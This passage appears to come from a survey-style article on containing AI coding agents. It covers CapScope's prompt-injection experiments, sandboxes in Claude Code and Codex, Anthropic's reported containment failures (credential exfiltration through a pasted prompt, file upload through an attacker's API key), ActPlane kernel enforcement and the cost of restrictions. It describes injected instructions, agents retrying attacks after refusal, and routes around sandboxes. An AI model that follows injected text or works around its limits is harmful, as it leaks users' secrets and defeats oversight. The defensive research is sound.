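The shared policy fails because it has to include everything that any agent needs. CapScope blocks the write without assessing the notice. The runner can still report the request to the main agent, which then has to decide what to do.

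### The experiment

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed an injection in the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The injection asked the agent to run a program in the project or write to one of its files, an action that might be reasonable in other circumstances but wasn't part of the repair. They tested each combination three times under each of four types of authorisation, for a total of 300 runs, all with the small model Qwen3.5-Flash.

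| Authorisation | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Shared task policy | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it banned actions like deleting whole folders, and none of the attacks involved actions of that kind. CapScope didn't make the model harder to mislead. The model attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness stopped it in all but three of those runs.

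Limiting the main agent was probably at least as important as separating the two sub-agents, the runner and the patcher. Of the 33 attacks that got past the shared policy, 25 came through the README, AGENTS.md or a skill file, which the main agent normally reads. Only four came through test output.

All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways such an attack can succeed. A sub-agent may get a wider permission than it needs, such as access to a whole folder instead of one file. Or the injected text may influence how the main agent describes the subtask, so that the sub-agent gets exactly the permission the attacker wants. CapScope contains this second problem, called authority drift, only to the extent that the ceiling on permissions is low.

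CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In another two, the runner worked out the right edit, but the main agent never passed it to a sub-agent that could make it. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time. Much of the delay came after refusals. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the agent attempted the attack more than once, with no person present to tell it to stop.

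CapScope was tested on only five small bugs with one model, so we can't tell how it would do on a large migration, where the necessary permissions would be much harder to predict from file names. The file names themselves could also contain an injection, which the experiment didn't test.

### Permitted actions can still do harm

Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately holds. If the patcher reads a hostile comment in the source folder, it has both the attacker's instruction and permission to edit the code there.

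An allowed command can also run untrusted code. Pytest loads the project's own files, so a planted fixture that can print a false notice could also change the key itself while the tests run. CapScope would detect only a permitted test command. CapScope doesn't protect secrets either, since any agent can use common search commands to read files outside its permitted folders.

These gaps exist because CapScope checks the call the model makes but has no control over what the resulting program does. Controlling that requires a sandbox that covers every program a command starts.

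### How a sandbox limits files and network traffic

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox that the company added to Claude Code in 2025. The sandbox uses operating system features to restrict shell commands. Commands can write only to the working folder and a few other places, and their network traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox that allows only approved domains. With these limits in place, Claude Code can run most commands without asking. In Anthropic's own use, permission prompts fell by 84%.

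File and network restrictions depend on each other. If commands can read private keys and contact any server, a misled agent can send the keys to an attacker. If the network is restricted but files aren't, the agent may be able to remove the network restriction. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command with unrestricted access to files can alter a start-up file or Claude Code's own settings, giving later commands more access than it had.

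It's safer still to keep secrets out of the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent never receives the user's GitHub credentials. Instead, it has a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance that the agent is pushing only to the agreed branch, and then adds the real credential.

Products differ a lot in how they use sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox by default, where commands have no network access and some sensitive folders, including Git's, are read-only. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not file-editing tools, hooks or local MCP servers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which studied the source code of eleven agents, judged Codex's investment in sandboxing the most serious and found no sandbox in Mistral Vibe.

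### What went wrong at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described several failures in unusual detail. Willison (2026) praised it because sandboxes rarely come with enough documentation for users to judge how far to trust them.

Three of the flaws let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook it found there. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

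The second failure came from a security exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one of its steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter on web pages or command output would not have caught it, and a model trained to rank instructions by source would have ranked it highly. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking access to the credentials or to the server.

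The third failure involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy checked the destination and let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's own server, which Cowork needs to work.

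Anthropic concludes from this that approving a domain grants the agent every function it can reach there, including any that can store or publish data. The "Comment and Control" attacks exploited the same weakness to leak secrets through GitHub. Cowork's proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The standard components, such as the virtual machine software, held up in all these cases. The failures were in the parts Anthropic wrote itself, including the proxy. A team that builds its own sandbox should probably expect the same.

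### Enforcing a project's rules in the operating system

A sandbox can keep an agent out of a folder, but it can't easily enforce a rule such as "run the tests before committing", which depends on what has already happened. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,361 rules for agents from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. For 83% of these, the operating system could in principle observe whether an agent complied, though many concern file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. About 16% depended on the order of events or on where data had gone.

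ActPlane enforces such rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or start another program. A model translates each rule into a short formal statement. Under the testing rule, a commit is allowed only if the test command has finished successfully since the last change to the source. The kernel tracks these events and, much as Flowsh does, labels programs and files by what has influenced them. ActPlane can then block an action, end the program responsible or just send a warning. It also gives the agent feedback on which rule it broke and how to comply.

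Agents can add rules for themselves and their sub-agents, but they can't remove inherited ones:

policy(sub-agent) = policy(parent) + local rules

As with Derive in CapScope, delegation can only tighten the limits. Only the rules loaded before the agent starts offer real protection against an attacker, because a misled agent can write useless rules for itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules with 190 recorded coding tasks. In 114 of these tasks, the agent broke a rule directly, through a script it had written earlier, or through a command that looked harmless. A model judged whether the agent ended up complying.

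| System | Correct outcomes | Violations put right |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that match tool calls | 45.3% | 38 of 114 |
| A model that reviews tool calls | 48.4% | 44 of 114 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 of 114 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 of 114 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 of 114 |

The systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. ActPlane's advantage came from the other two groups, where the forbidden action happened inside another program and the systems that check tool calls mostly missed it.

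Without the explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations (75% instead of 77%), but the agent rarely went on to do what the rule required. Explanations matter more for correcting honest mistakes than for stopping attacks, where blocking the action is already a success. The full version also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 cases where the agent had followed the rules, mostly because the translated rule was too broad.

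In a second test with 361 office tasks, an agent behaved unsafely in 106 without protection. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), using rules that a model had written from the task description alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In these tasks the user's own request led to the harm, so the result provides little evidence about injection.

ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. A determined agent could still get around some rules. For example, a rule triggered by the Git program won't be triggered by another program that does the same job, although the kernel can still monitor that program's files and network connections.

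### Why outside limits survive compaction and injection

Compaction and injection both work by changing the context. CapScope's Invoke rule shows why that isn't enough to change a limit stored elsewhere. An agent's state has two parts, its store of permissions and its context:

⟨Σ ; context⟩

Whether a call may run depends only on Σ, the tool and its arguments. Neither compaction nor injection changes Σ, so the same calls are permitted before and after, even if the summary drops every rule or the new text contains a claim that the user approved everything.

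Withholding a permission has an advantage over pinning a rule in the context, where a false claim of authority could still override the rule in Chen's tests. If the user in the failing-test example had withheld permission to write to the test file, the agent could not have edited it with its own tools, even if it forgot the user's request or read that the maintainers had cancelled it. A sandbox would have to impose the same limit on shell commands.

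The context still determines what the agent does within its limits. It also affects which permissions the agent requests for its sub-agents, as CapScope's three failures showed. Some rules can't be turned into limits. Zheng and colleagues found that 17% of the rules in instruction files concern things like reasoning or style, which no operating system can check.

The argument also depends on the agent being unable to change Σ. GitHub Copilot did not meet this condition when it could edit its own confirmation settings, and neither does a sandbox that restricts the network but leaves the settings file writable.

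### Setup and blocked work

A sandbox can't protect people who find it too much trouble to set up. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two additional packages, and some versions of Ubuntu also need a special security profile. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although an administrator can make Claude Code stop instead. Isolation can also make it harder for a company to monitor its own agents. Security software on an employee's computer can't look inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on logs collected afterwards.

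The best measurement of how much legitimate work restrictions prevent is in *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, first with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally under a strict policy that also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 domains commonly used by developers, plus those of the harness's maker.

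Under the strict policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more. Completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in completion rate, while its cost rose by only 21%.

Seven tasks became impossible because the policy forbade something they required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone reduced it to 66.9%, so the file and network limits lowered it by only another 1.8 percentage points. Teams whose agents already run as ordinary users may therefore see only a small drop in task success if they add those limits.

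The losses were concentrated in the 32 tasks that needed a different solution because the benchmark's own no longer worked under the strict policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while the agents did about as well as before on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's solution still worked. A team could similarly predict problems with a new policy by running its usual build and test commands under it before applying it to an agent.

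Agents that hit a limit rarely gave up, and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool it couldn't download. The agents received only ordinary error messages. Explanations like ActPlane's might have saved some of that effort, but nobody has tested them on these tasks.

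Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions and ran no attacks. Their strict policy isn't necessarily safe. If approving a domain allows every function available there, a list of 205 approved domains leaves an attacker many places to send data.

### Permissions that widen over time

Users feel pressure to loosen limits that block their work, and a loosened limit often stays that way. In Claude Code, a command that fails in the sandbox can be retried outside it, normally after an approval. But if the user has previously written a rule allowing that command, the rule also covers the retry, so the command runs unrestricted without a prompt. Users can also exclude a program from the sandbox if it causes trouble there. If that program takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then run the program, which follows the new instructions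 with the user's full privileges. Administrators can turn off the retry, and if they do so centrally, a project's own settings can no longer exclude programs either.

CapScope avoids this build-up by starting every task with an empty ceiling. It therefore has to make a new prediction for each task, which may be too narrow, as it was in two of the 75 runs.

Instruction files can also lead an agent to ask for more than it needs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, turn least privilege into a test. A model lists the permissions that a file's instructions call for. The agent then does a task once with all of them and once with each one removed. A permission p is unnecessary for the task if

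Pass(Y) and Pass(Y₋p) and A(C₋p) ⊊ A(C)

Y and Y₋p are the finished work with and without permission p, and Pass means the work passes the task's tests. The last part requires that removing p reduces what the agent can do, because a broader permission might cover the same file. Aletheia flags any file that requests an unnecessary permission.

Aletheia flagged all 314 poisoned rule files from the AIShellJack study and only 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of $0.22 per file. However, Shi and colleagues used only one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs very few permissions. In that test, a legitimate instruction to upload a finished release would look just as unnecessary as an attempt to steal a file. A team also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia flags, because an agent with two editing tools can work without either one but not without both.
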